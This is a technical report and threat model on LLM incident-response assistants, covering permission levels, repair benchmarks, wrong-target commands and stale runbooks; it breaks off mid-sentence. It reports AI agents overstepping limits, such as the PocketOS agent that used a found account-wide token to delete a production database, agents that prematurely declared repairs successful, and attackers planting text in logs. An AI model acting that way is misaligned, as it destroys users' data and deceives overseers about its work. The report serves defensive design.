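# Threat model for an LLM incident-response assistant: wrong targets, stale runbooks, excess telemetry and data leaks

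## What an incident-response assistant does and what it can reach

An incident-response assistant is a large language model (LLM) connected to the tools an organisation uses to run its online software. When the software fails, the assistant investigates the fault and proposes or performs a repair. Amazon Web Services and Microsoft sell such assistants, and Google has built one for its own engineers.

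Incident response is older than LLM assistants. A company with an online service keeps an engineer on call at all hours. Monitoring software checks the service and pages that engineer when, say, too many requests fail. The engineer has to get the service running again, sometimes before anyone understands the cause. Practitioners call the wider discipline site reliability engineering, or SRE.

Most of the evidence is telemetry, meaning the logs, metrics and traces that a running system emits. A log line records one event, a metric is a number tracked over time, such as the error rate, and a trace follows a single request through all the services that handle it. Engineers also rely on runbooks, which are written procedures for diagnosing or repairing a known kind of fault. Microsoft's papers call them troubleshooting guides. A remediation is an action meant to end the incident, such as a restart,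 a rollback to the previous version, or a failover, which moves the work to a standby. Its target is the exact resource it changes.

An alert reports a symptom, which may be far from the underlying fault. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, give the example of a payment service whose new release accumulates objects in memory. Payments slow down, the checkout service retries the slow calls, and the retries add traffic until an alert fires. A restart helps only temporarily, whereas rolling back the release removes the fault.

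The running example is a similar but invented case. An online shop runs a service named "checkout" in three places. European customers use checkout-prod-eu, American customers use checkout-prod-us, and checkout-staging-eu is a test copy with no customers. Checkout-prod-eu writes 2,000 log lines a second, one per request. One afternoon the team deploys a new version, and 12% of EU requests, about 240 a second, begin to fail. The cause is an exhausted connection pool. The service shares a fixed number of open database connections among its requests, and a request fails if none is free.

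An engineer wrote the team's runbook for this symptom 14 months ago, and its remedy is to fail over to a second database, orders-db-2. The team has since turned orders-db-2 into a reporting copy, whose data lags behind the live orders. The sensible repair is to roll back the deployment in checkout-prod-eu.

### From alert to repair

Budichenko's *AI Agents for Incident Response* describes the human routine in five steps: an alert fires, then the engineer checks the playbook, collects context, correlates it, and fixes the problem. Budichenko then assigns the routine to an AI agent, with a question mark after the last step. The assistant's loop is much the same, though the order of the middle steps varies by product.

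The assistant starts work when a monitoring rule detects that the EU error rate has crossed a threshold. The text of the alert enters the assistant's context, which is the text the model uses to decide on its next step. At Google this happens before a human sees anything. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes a system named AI Alert that intercepts the page and spends about two minutes querying monitoring data, logs, recent changes and dependency graphs in parallel. AI Alert then attaches its findings to the alert, with links to the source data.

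The assistant next queries telemetry. The model can inspect or change a server only by calling tools, which are functions such as a log search or a service restart. The model writes the tool's name and arguments, ordinary software runs the call, and the result goes back into the context. Many vendors now connect models to tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for describing tools to models. For checkout, the assistant might retrieve the error rate by region, then a sample of failed requests, then the list of recent deployments.

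An incident-response assistant spends most of its steps reading information about the system. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) recorded what agents did on 90 simulated failures in live systems running on Kubernetes, the standard software for managing containers. The agents issued 19 to 28 read commands on average before first attempting a repair, and commands that only inspect the cluster made up 60 to 72% of all tool calls.

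The assistant also searches the company's documents for runbooks and tickets from similar past incidents. Papapanagiotou and colleagues rate such incidents as perhaps the most important source for Google's automated hypotheses. In the checkout case, the search ranks the runbook first because its title matches the symptom, but matching on wording can't detect that the role of orders-db-2 has changed.

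The assistant forms a diagnosis from all this, or finds that it cannot yet. Zhao and colleagues distinguish agents from older tools by what they can do in the second case. Older tools ran a fixed sequence from data to answer, while an agent can make another observation when the evidence does not separate its remaining hypotheses. At each step it may query, test, act, escalate to a human or stop. On *Incident-Arena*, the benchmark with the newest repair results, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) counted an average of 68 steps and 4 million tokens (word fragments) per attempt.

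The last steps are the repair and a check that it worked. The assistant names an action and a target, here a rollback in checkout-prod-eu, and either hands the proposal to the engineer or carries it out. Google's AI Operator, which carries out repairs itself, then waits for a set period. It ends the loop if the alert clears and investigates again if it doesn't. When it cannot find a cause, or the case falls outside its limits, it passes its whole investigation history to a human.

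### Three levels of permission

How much harm a bad diagnosis can do depends on what the assistant may do with it. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, define a level of autonomy as a set of three things:

A = (T_read, T_write, G)

T_read is the set of tools that can only read, T_write is the set of tools that can change something, and G is the set of gates the assistant cannot bypass, such as a policy check or a human approval. Most deployments use one of three combinations of these sets.

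| Level | Tools and gates | In the checkout incident |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | T_write is empty | The assistant reports "pool exhausted since the deployment", and the engineer does the rest |
| Write with approval | T_write has members, and G includes a human decision on each change | The assistant prepares the rollback, and it runs once the engineer approves |
| Autonomous write | T_write has members, and G holds only automatic checks | The assistant rolls back and informs the engineer |

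Published scales number these levels differently, so a level quoted by a vendor can be confusing. An L2 system is a read-only investigator on the scale of Zhao and colleagues, but on Google's scale it carries out changes in production after a human approves them.

Zhao and colleagues audited 22 LLM-based research systems by what each did in its evaluation, not what its designers intended. Fourteen only advised, six investigated with read access, and two could write within narrow limits. Neither of those two has been tested in a controlled comparison in production. Google reports a system with more autonomy, AI Operator, which acts alone on minor incidents but needs a human to accept critical operations. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report running it across thousands of incidents but do not give an error rate.

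Permissions are usually set by the rule of least privilege, which gives each person or program only the access its task requires, and only for as long as the task lasts. Google's version for agents forbids them from using their developers' standing credentials, because a single errant prompt could then bring down serving infrastructure worldwide. Each agent has its own identity and receives access on demand. Any interface open to agents must offer a dry run that predicts the effect of a change. For checkout, least privilege would mean read access to EU telemetry and, for the length of the incident, the right to roll back one service in one environment. The rule covers read access too, because read-only access can also cause harm.

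Least privilege can limit an assistant's ability to make repairs. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a mapping study, reports a test on a live 5G network core in which giving agents access to tools raised their average repair success from 10.9% to 61.1% over 900 experiments. An assistant without tools is safe mostly because it can do so little. Narrow permissions also don't prevent every wrong change. Fu and colleagues gave their agents scoped access, but in 448 failed attempts the agent still changed a setting that the task did not allow. Permission to edit one service's configuration usually covers many settings, only a few of which are relevant to the repair.

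### How well assistants diagnose and repair

Scores have risen quickly, so older figures are out of date. In 2025, Jha et al. reported in *ITBench* that agents resolved 11.4% of their SRE scenarios. Budichenko quotes a figure from the same period, 11.34% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 335 real failure cases. In spring 2026, Clark and colleagues ported problems from ITBench and AIOpsLab, another early benchmark, to their own system, and the best agent repaired 83.3% of them.

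Part of that rise reflects easy tests. Clark and colleagues note that 8 of 18 ITBench repair problems can be solved by a loop that restarts components until the alert stops. Across all 90 of their own problems, agents correctly diagnosed 38.1% to 72.6% and successfully repaired 40.4% to 78.5%, depending on the agent and the model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Kimi K2.5, all of which have newer successors). Thirteen of the problems, including failing disks and overloads that sustain themselves after the trigger is gone, had no counterpart in the older benchmarks. On those 13, the agent that scored 83.3% both diagnosed and repaired only 17.9%, compared with 63.7% on the problems ported from those benchmarks.

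When Clark and colleagues added unrelated, short-lived disturbances to these runs, correct diagnoses fell by 2 to 11 percentage points for every pairing of agent and model. The agents tended to settle on the first plausible anomaly, and some found evidence of the true cause but dismissed it because it did not fit their explanation. Repairs also succeeded in 22–62% of the cases where the diagnosis was wrong, so a cleared alert is weak evidence that the assistant diagnosed the incident correctly.

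Diagnosis alone was still hard for the best models in spring 2026. When Artificial Analysis and IBM launched *ITBench-AA* (2026) in May, frontier models scored below 50% on identifying the components responsible for a Kubernetes failure. According to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, the test uses offline snapshots of incidents, so it does not measure repairs, and an agent cannot probe the system to check a guess.

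*Incident-Arena* tests the most recent models and uses the strictest definition of a repair. Fu and colleagues planted faults in three working applications, gave ten models an hour per attempt, and ran 3,000 attempts on 20 tasks. To pass, an agent had to bring the service back within its normal bounds while traffic continued. The repair also had to survive a restart or a recurrence of the trigger, leave protected data intact and stay within the permitted scope. The best configuration, GPT-6 Astra at its second-highest reasoning setting, passed 64.3% of the time. Averaged over all settings, Astra passed 59%, Claude Opus 5.5 54%, and the weakest models 26%. The order of the top two is uncertain because each task was attempted only three times per setting. The tasks also lack variety, as 13 of the 20 use the same application.

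Agents typically took their first correct action within 3.3 minutes. In 1,638 attempts, the agent carried out every action in the reference solution, but 41% of those attempts still failed. In about half of these failures, the repair was right, but the agent declared success before the service had recovered, while a backlog was still draining or damaged records were still in place. In most of the other failures, the agent made a further change that undid its own work. Raising the reasoning setting from lowest to highest increased the pass rate only from 39.2% to 43.8%, and more than doubled the cost of an attempt.

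Overlapping incidents are even harder to handle. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) injected about sixty faults into a running system within an hour, so that about six were active at any time. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, and no method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active. A fixed set of rules with no LLM came second, at 33.5. The load was deliberately heavy, each fault lasted only four to twelve minutes, and the models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, were chosen to fit a budget of under $8 a run. The results therefore describe performance under stress and are a poor guide to how the strongest models would do on an ordinary shift.

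Few of these tests include people, so it is hard to say how much worse an assistant is than an engineer. Fu and colleagues cite one that does, DBA-Bench, a set of faults in live PostgreSQL databases. Human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of scenarios, compared with 17.9% for the best automated baseline. Newer models may have narrowed the gap, but checkout's problem is also a database problem.

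Reports from production are more positive, but they come from the operators that built the systems. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that an automated hypothesis about the cause cut the mean time to mitigate an incident by 10%, and that a dashboard that assembles the evidence cut it by roughly 44% for the incidents it supports. Both tools leave the repair to a human. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* found no independent replication of any such production report. Bilal and colleagues find the same pattern across the whole literature, with fairly good evidence for reading and diagnosis but less as systems come closer to being able to change things.

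### A threat model for accidents and attackers

A threat model describes what can go wrong with a system and how. Security engineers build one from four parts. Assets are the things worth protecting. For checkout, these are the orders in the database, the customers' ability to pay, the personal data in the logs, and the credentials that give access to all of these. Actors are the people and systems that can affect the assets. They include the on-call engineer, the colleague who wrote the runbook 14 months ago, the company that hosts the model, and anyone on the internet who can send checkout a request. Entry points are the places where text or commands come in, such as an alert, a log line, a ticket or a chat message. Trust boundaries are the points where data or authority passes between parties that are trusted to different degrees.

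A threat model for an incident-response assistant has to cover accidents as well as attacks. Traditional threat models assume an adversary, which would leave out most of what the benchmarks found. Even with no attacker, the best agents failed at more than a fifth of the repairs on the full *SREGym* set and more than a third on *Incident-Arena*. An accident and an attack can also cause harm through the same action. If the assistant fails checkout over to orders-db-2, customers see outdated orders whether it was following an old runbook or a sentence that somebody planted in a log. Bilal and colleagues therefore list wrong diagnoses, outdated evidence and unsafe tool use alongside prompt manipulation. Limiting which databases the assistant can switch to blocks the bad failover in both cases.

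The choice of controls still depends on whether the threat is an accident or an attack, because only an attacker searches for gaps in a defence. A filter that stops nineteen mistakes in twenty works well against accidents, but it may be worth very little against someone who can try twenty variants.

Following the loop from the first customer request to the final report, the checkout assistant meets eight trust boundaries.

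| Boundary | What crosses it | In the checkout incident |
|---|---|---|
| Outside user to telemetry | Text that customers or bots send | Parts of each request end up in a log line |
| Telemetry to context | Query results | The EU logs grow by 7.2 million lines an hour, any of which a query can return |
| Documents to context | Runbooks and old tickets | The 14-month-old advice to use orders-db-2 |
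| Company to model provider | The whole context, if an outside company hosts the model | Log lines about customers leave the shop's own systems |
| Model to tool | Text that becomes a command, with the authority of the tool's credential | "Roll back", plus the name of a target |
| Assistant to approver | A proposal and the reasons for it | The engineer decides on the basis of the assistant's own summary |
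| One environment to another | Credentials that work in both | A login for checkout-prod-eu that also opens checkout-prod-us |
| Assistant to its readers | Reports in tickets and chat channels | Staff and contractors who have no access to the logs themselves |

A read-only assistant sends no write commands from the model to its tools and submits no changes for approval, but all the boundaries that carry data remain.

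Four failures can occur along this path. The assistant can act on the wrong service, environment or database if a command names the wrong target and the credential allows it. It can follow a runbook that no longer matches the system if the document enters the context without a check on its age. It can collect more telemetry than the incident needs when it moves data from the log store into the context. Incident data can also reach people or systems that should not have it through the model provider, a tool call or the final report. An outsider who gets text into the logs can try to cause any of the four.

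## Acting on the wrong service, environment or database

A wrong-target action is a valid command that changes the wrong resource. In the checkout incident, the assistant should roll back the new version in checkout-prod-eu. If it rolls back checkout-prod-us instead, it takes a working release away from American customers. If it rolls back checkout-staging-eu, which has no customers, it breaks nothing, but 240 European requests a second keep failing. If the assistant then reports success and the engineer takes ten minutes to discover the mistake, another 144,000 requests fail.

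### From a name in an alert to a changed resource

An alert describes the faulty system in words written for people, such as "checkout EU, error rate 12%". The assistant has to turn this into an identifier, the exact string that the platform uses for a resource. Some identifiers are readable names, but others are random characters, as is common for volumes, the virtual disks that hold a database's files. The tool sends the identifier to the platform's programming interface (API) with a credential, often a token that works like a password for programs. The API carries out the operation if the identifier exists and the credential permits it, without checking whether the resource is the one involved in the incident.

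If checkout runs on Kubernetes, the correct rollback is a single command:

`kubectl rollout undo deployment/checkout --namespace checkout-prod-eu`

A namespace is a named section of a Kubernetes system, and in this example each environment has its own. Only the last word of the command determines whether it affects European or American customers. Six kinds of error can put the wrong resource into a command like this.

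| Error | How it could happen in the checkout incident |
|---|---|
| Misdiagnosis | The assistant blames the orders database for the exhausted connections and restarts it, though the new release is at fault |
| Similar names | It writes checkout-prod-us or checkout-staging-eu for checkout-prod-eu |
| Inherited default | It leaves out the namespace, and the command runs in whichever one the engineer last selected |
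| Invented or reused identifier | It makes up a volume ID, or copies one from an old ticket about another environment |
| Selector that matches too much | It restarts everything labelled "app=checkout", which covers all three environments |
| State that changed after the check | A colleague deploys a fix while the assistant is still working, so "undo the last release" now removes the fix and brings back the faulty version |

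An outdated runbook or a sentence planted in a log can also supply the wrong name.

Of the six errors, misdiagnosis has the most evidence. It was common on *SREGym*, and large environments may be harder still. *TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues, 2025) gave agents more than 18,000 tools, nearly 17,000 of them for Microsoft's Azure cloud. On the hardest Azure tasks, the strongest models failed almost completely, partly because they could not identify what was wrong with a broken application. There were only seven of these tasks, and the models date from 2025. Misdiagnosis is also the hardest error to catch, because the assistant changes exactly the resource it meant to change, so a check that compares the command with the assistant's plan will find no discrepancy.

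There is little data on how often agents confuse targets with similar names. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) lists confusion between production and staging among the ways agents fail, but does not count cases. The best-known example is a human error at GitLab, which hosts software projects. Its site ran on a primary database named db1.cluster.gitlab.com, with a standby copy named db2.cluster.gitlab.com (GitLab, 2017). On 31 January 2017, spammers overloaded the database and the copying from db1 to db2 began having problems (InfoQ, 2017). Late that evening, an engineer suspected that an empty data directory on db2 was blocking a fresh copy and tried to remove it. He ran the command on db1 by mistake and noticed after a second or two. About 4.5 GB of roughly 300 GB was left.

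GitLab never recovered the database changes made between 17:20 and midnight, and it estimates that the loss affected 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. The engineer was responding to an incident and ran a valid command that he had the authority to run, but he ran it on the wrong one of two hosts whose names differed by one digit.

Invented identifiers are often harmless, because the API finds no such resource and returns an error. A real identifier that belongs to something else is more dangerous. The nearest measurement comes from source code editing. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) covers 640 edits to 224 Python files. When an edit named the function to replace, it hit a different function of the same name 12.7% of the time. When an edit gave line numbers and the file had since shifted by one line, it corrupted the file 99.1% of the time without raising an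 error, which Althoubi calls a silent failure. Edits that had to quote the existing code exactly never landed in the wrong place, because a quotation that didn't match caused an error. These rates may not carry over to infrastructure, but the same problems can occur there, since a name like "checkout" can refer to more than one resource and a volume ID from last month's ticket can be out of date.

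Changes of state matter because the effect of a command depends on when it runs. Labarta, Pahde and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity*, had ten open-weight models repair faults in a small emulated network. They scored each command by its effect on d, the number of broken elements left to fix:

a = d_before − d_after − 1

A command scores 0 if it repairs one element, −1 if it has no effect, and −2 or lower if it breaks something. The same command can help, do nothing or cause harm, depending on the state of the network. A check at 14:02 is therefore weak evidence of what a command will do at 14:05 if someone has deployed in between.

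### How the credential limits the damage

Let I be the set of changes that the task requires, and C the set of all changes that the assistant's credentials permit. A wrong-target action always lies in C but outside I. If h(x) is the harm done by change x, then

harm of one wrong call ≤ the largest h(x) among the changes in C that are not in I

An action's blast radius is the harm it can still do after all technical limits have applied. A better model makes wrong calls rarer, but the worst possible call stays just as harmful until someone narrows the credential's permissions or makes the harm easier to repair.

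Suppose the assistant deletes and recreates the staging database in checkout-staging-eu to rehearse the checkout rollback from a clean start. The planned changes affect only one test database, but the worst outcome of a mistake depends on what the assistant's credential allows it to do.

| What the credential covers | Worst wrong target | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| checkout-staging-eu only | Another part of the test system | The team rebuilds a test system |
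| All EU environments | The orders database behind checkout-prod-eu | Up to 2,000 requests a second fail, and the shop loses orders placed since the last backup |
| The whole company account | A production database together with its backups | The shop may have nothing to restore from |

C is easy to underestimate because it includes every credential the assistant can find, as well as the one its operators gave it. This is what went wrong at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, when it used a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The evidence comes largely from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, an account by the company's founder, Jer Crane.

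Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in staging when it found credentials that did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It looked for a token to do this and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, unaware that it also permitted deletions. A single API call then deleted the production database in nine seconds, along with the backups, which were on the same volume. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old, and the next morning customers arrived at rental firms that could not find their bookings.

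When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a model writes such an explanation after the action, and it may not match what produced the action. The explanation also doesn't show whether the agent had the wrong volume's ID or the correct ID of a volume that staging and production shared.

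Railway confirmed the central facts. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the agent found a token with account-wide access on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. His account differs from Crane's on two points. Crane wrote that nobody could restrict a Railway token to one environment. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, though he concedes that the process for creating one did not make the choice obvious. He also says Railway held backups off-site and recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's confirmation of the recovery, dated 27 April. Neither man is a neutral witness, since Crane had contacted lawyers by the time he published and Abdelwahab's post also promotes Railway's products.

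Permissions are also central to a dispute about a December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services that involved Amazon's coding agent, Kiro. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report that cited four people familiar with the matter. They said engineers let Kiro make certain changes and the agent determined that it had to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused a 13-hour outage.

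Amazon rejected this version. It blamed the interruption on user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The event affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud costs, in one of 39 regions. Amazon called the newspaper's claim of a second event entirely false. According to Engadget, Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default but that the employee had "broader permissions than expected".

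These accounts differ more about blame than about events. Amazon's statement does not address whether Kiro deleted the environment, and the newspaper's account is compatible with a misconfigured role. Amazon is right that the role determined how much damage was possible, but the agent is still relevant because an engineer with the same role might never have chosen to delete a live environment. Neither account identifies the environment Kiro was supposed to change, so this may have been a bad action on the right target. Fortune (2026) later reported that internal Amazon documents had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents" until someone removed the reference. That report concerns a wider series of outages and does not establish what happened in December.

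The public case closest to incident response comes from a single unverified forum post. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, Railway customer johanstivenrengifo reports asking Railway's built-in assistant to analyse a connection error. The assistant allegedly deleted the database and its disk, which held about 400 MB of production backups, and set up an empty replacement. An empty database accepts connections, so the original error may well have cleared. The user had asked only for an analysis, not for any changes, so a read-only credential would have been enough. Abdelwahab writes that this assistant shows the user every destructive operation for review. If both accounts are accurate, either the user approved the deletion or Railway added the review step later.

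### How often agents do destructive things

The largest count also concerns coding agents. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, collected 16,586 public bug reports about 13 AI coding systems from GitHub. Three language models filtered the reports, and human annotators then confirmed 547 safety failures. Agents violated an explicit instruction in 221 of these, performed a destructive operation in 134 and bypassed access controls in 100. The categories overlap because one report can describe several failures. Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 failures as high or critical in severity, and 170 led to data loss.

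These numbers don't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many tasks the same agents completed without harm. The 134 destructive operations are 24% of the confirmed failures, but users probably report a deleted database more readily than a small annoyance. The categories also don't isolate wrong targets, since a destructive operation may hit the wrong resource or hit the right one without permission. In one clear report of a wrong target, an agent left the directory it was authorised to use and changed source files in a separate project.

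The counts do show that such failures occur in ordinary work, with no attacker involved. More than 65% arose during bug fixing, setup or configuration, which resemble incident repair more than writing new features does. None of the 185 academic papers that Al Hasan and Biswas reviewed dealt with destructive operations or access-control bypasses by agents.

### Why a validity check passes the wrong target

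Some systems inspect each command before it runs. Althoubi built a verifier that checks whether a shell command follows the shell's grammar, whether the program exists on the machine, and whether the program's help text lists the options used. On 9,930 commands for 482 tools, the verifier caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. The grammar and program checks caught half of all errors with no false alarms. The options check accounted for the remaining detections and all the false alarms. A typical inspection takes under three milliseconds and needs no second model.

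These rates come from artificial errors, which Althoubi made by altering valid commands and which made up four fifths of the test set. Real assistants probably make far fewer such mistakes, since all 42 commands that Althoubi took from a Claude model were valid. If 50 of an assistant's 1,000 commands (5%) were invalid, the verifier would catch 48 of them but also flag 95 valid commands, so about two warnings in three would be false. One variant of the verifier lowers the false-alarm rate to 7.0% by not judging a particularly ambiguous kind of option. Althoubi suggests blocking a command only if it fails the grammar or program check, and issuing a warning for a suspicious option.

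None of this helps if the target is wrong. A rollback in checkout-prod-us follows the shell's grammar, calls an installed program and uses a documented option. The verifier checks the command's form, which stays the same when "eu" is changed to "us". A stricter check that the namespace exists would also pass, because checkout-prod-us exists, as would a permission check if the credential covers both regions. The command is wrong because European customers are the ones seeing errors, and that fact appears nowhere in the command. Althoubi states that the verifier checks whether a command can run as written and leaves it to other safeguards to determine whether it is the right command.

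He and Yu illustrate the problem with a hypothetical database agent that needs to free disk space. It finds a folder named /backups/active/, takes "active" to mean backups still in progress, and deletes the contents, which are the only usable restore points. The command's syntax is correct, and the agent has permission to run it.

He and Yu propose showing each change and the evidence for it to several validator models from different families. A separate program carries out the change only if enough of them approve. On 500 constructed scenarios, this reduced approvals of unsafe changes from 18.5% with a single validator to 0.3%, and added a median delay of 1.45 to 4.12 seconds. However, they tested their own system and left ambiguous scenarios out of the results. Those scenarios could easily include confusion between two similar environments. Validators that all read the same incomplete evidence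 may also make the same mistake.

Labarta and colleagues try to predict harm from signals inside the model while it writes a command. Their predictors missed 28% to 38% fewer cases than a baseline that used only visible information, such as the command, the state of the network and the model's confidence. The method requires access to the model's internal activations, which a company that rents a model from a provider usually lacks. The network in the study had only one router and six hosts, and the models had at most 35 billion parameters.

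### Controls and their gaps

Limiting each credential to one environment stops similar names, inherited defaults and broad selectors from causing damage in another. If the assistant's token covers only checkout-staging-eu, the API rejects any request to delete something in checkout-prod-eu, whatever the model has written.

Limiting a token to one environment does not prevent mistakes within that environment. The assistant needs write access to production to repair a production fault, and a token for all of checkout-prod-eu still lets it restart the wrong database. Narrowing the token to one service and one operation helps, but only if the operators can predict which service will need the repair. If staging and production share a volume, a staging token may also give the assistant access to live data.

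A broader credential within the assistant's reach defeats the control, as PocketOS found, so operators have to keep other tokens off the machine where the assistant runs. Abdelwahab describes one way to do this, in which the customer logs in through a browser and selects the projects the agent may access, and Railway issues a short-lived token that is never stored in a file. His claim that an agent using this connection cannot go rogue is too strong, because even with a fixed list of tools, the agent still chooses which resource to act on within each selected project.

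In He and Yu's design, agents cannot send free-form commands. An agent fills in a contract that lists the target resources, the operations and the conditions that must still hold afterwards, and a trusted program executes it. For a checkout alert, ordinary software could read the service and region from the alert's labels, look them up in an inventory and require exactly one match. With the target already set, the assistant would choose only the action, so it could not mistype a name or copy an old ID.

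The executing program can also confirm the target just before acting. The request would describe the expected resource, for example "production, EU, running this afternoon's release", and the program would refuse if any part were untrue. Edits that quote existing code work on the same principle. Althoubi used it to build an editing tool that refuses whenever a match is uncertain, and the tool made one silent error in 8,320 trials. However, when files had changed in the meantime, it applied only 51% of single edits, compared with 98% for a more permissive method. In an outage, each refusal causes delay. The program can't make this check if the request contains only a volume ID, so Althoubi recommends avoiding interfaces that rely on such identifiers.

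Restricting the assistant to one target early does not prevent misdiagnosis and can make it worse. If an alert fires on checkout but the fault is in the payment service, the assistant is confined to checkout. It has to be able to request a different target, but it may request the wrong one if its diagnosis is wrong.

A dry run previews a change and is most useful for catching a selector that matches too many resources. If the plan involves one resource and the preview lists three, software can stop the command automatically. Railway's dashboard similarly collects changes and shows the differences before they take effect.

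But a preview describes whatever target the command names, even if it is the wrong one. The preview for checkout-prod-us would show one service, one rollback and no errors, just like the preview for checkout-prod-eu. Someone has to compare the named target with the intended one, and a tired approver may not. A preview also goes out of date if a colleague deploys before the command runs. Kubernetes can reject an update if the object has changed since the caller last read it, but this does not cover changes in other systems the object depends on. Most previews also leave out indirect effects, such as the extra load a restart puts on neighbouring services. An agent can bypass the preview if the API accepts direct calls, as Railway's did.

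**Reversible actions.** An undo feature reduces the harm of a wrong call but doesn't make the call less likely. Railway already had such a feature for deleted volumes, and Abdelwahab describes in another post how its software schedules deletions for later by default. But the 48-hour delay applied only in the dashboard, and deletions through the API took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the delay to the API.

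Undoing an action restores the resource but doesn't reverse what happened in the meantime. If the assistant rolls back checkout-prod-us by mistake, the team can redeploy the correct version within minutes, but customers who gave up on a purchase may not return, and the team cannot recall emails or payments that already went out. Someone also has to notice the error before the undo period ends, and 48 hours may be too short for a database that only a monthly report uses. The assistant's credential must not allow it to end the undo period early, because the same faulty plan that led it to delete the database could lead it to do that too.

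**Separate backups.** A backup helps against deletion only if it lies outside C. If one credential can delete both a volume and its backups, the backups add little protection. PocketOS recovered its recent data because Railway kept copies elsewhere that the agent's call did not destroy, but the company still spent about three days working from old data and reconstructing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

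Restoring a backup does not recover data written since it was made. GitLab took snapshots of its database only once every 24 hours, and the loss could have been much larger if an engineer had not happened to make one by hand about six hours before the accident. Backups also don't help if the assistant restarts or rolls back the wrong service, because the harm is lost service rather than lost data. Restoring a backup also overwrites whatever is on the target, which creates another chance to choose the wrong target. GitLab's engineer deleted the live database while trying to rebuild its standby copy.

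## Following a runbook that no longer matches the system

A stale runbook has at least one step that is no longer correct for the system. The checkout runbook was correct when an engineer wrote it 14 months ago, but the system has changed since then and nobody has edited the runbook. Several ordinary kinds of change can make a runbook stale, and some are much easier to notice than others.

| Change | Example in the checkout system | What happens if the assistant follows the old step |
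|---|---|---|
| Renamed service | The team renames "shop-checkout" to "checkout" | The platform finds no such service and returns an error |
| Moved or repurposed database | Orders-db-2 becomes a reporting copy | The failover works, and customers get old data |
| Changed flag (an option on a command) | A restart option that used to let open requests finish now cuts them off | The restart works, and some customers lose a payment halfway |
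| Retired dependency | The team stops using a cache that the runbook tells the reader to clear | The call fails, or it clears a cache that nothing reads |

An outdated step is more dangerous when it still runs than when it fails. After an error, the assistant knows at once that the step is out of date and can look for something else. But orders-db-2 still exists under the same name and accepts connections, so a step written for its old job can still run even though the database now has a different one.

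### How the search chooses a runbook

Most assistants find runbooks by retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents and puts the best matches into the model's context. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) describes a RAG system that a team at Amazon Web Services (AWS) used on its own on-call tickets.

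The software first splits the documents into passages, usually called chunks. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a list of numbers, 1,536 of them in the AWS team's system, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When an alert arrives, the same model does this to the search query. The software compares the query q with each chunk d, most often by cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

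The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the bottom line removes the effect of their lengths. A score near 1 means the texts are about the same thing. The AWS team's system used a variant of this ranking that also avoids near-duplicates, and passed the best five chunks to the model.

Both lists depend only on wording, so giving orders-db-2 a new role changes neither. If the checkout runbook scores 0.90 against today's alert, it would have scored 0.90 against the same alert 14 months ago, when its advice was good. *Chronofy* (2026) gives a medical example in which a search by similarity alone may rank a patient's six-month-old heart reading above a recent one because the older one's wording fits the question better.

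Correcting the runbook doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that after someone revises one document, any related passage in the index can still lead to a confident wrong answer. For example, the checkout team might fix its runbook but forget the onboarding guide that repeats the old advice.

Splitting a runbook into chunks can make matters worse by separating a command from its date and warnings. Suppose the runbook opens with the date of its last test and the warning "only while orders-db-2 is a live standby", and the failover command comes 600 words later, in a different chunk. The search may return only the chunk with the command, so the assistant reads it without the date or the warning. An engineer who opened the page would have seen both. Copying the page's date and warnings into every chunk is an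 easy fix. None of the runbook studies discussed below measured how often splitting removes a warning, so the size of this problem is unknown.

Old tickets go stale in the same way, and they may be harder to deal with. The AWS team's assistant could search a memory of its previous responses, and the team's alarm pages carried notes on significant past tickets. A ticket records what happened, so nobody thinks of updating it. "Failed over to orders-db-2, alert cleared" is still true of last year's incident even if that fix no longer applies. The ticket may also rank above the runbook in a search, since it probably contains almost the same alert text. D'Antonio and Xie advise operators to keep an assistant from reading its own feedback directly, because its earlier output can lead it to bad solutions.

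### What models do with outdated text

A model could in principle read an old instruction and reject it. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested how often this happens. They collected 317 cases in which official advice had changed, 60 of them about software and the rest about medicine, law and platform policy. They asked models each question with and without a genuine but outdated document, and measured

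P = (correct answers that the outdated document turned wrong) / (answers that were correct without it)

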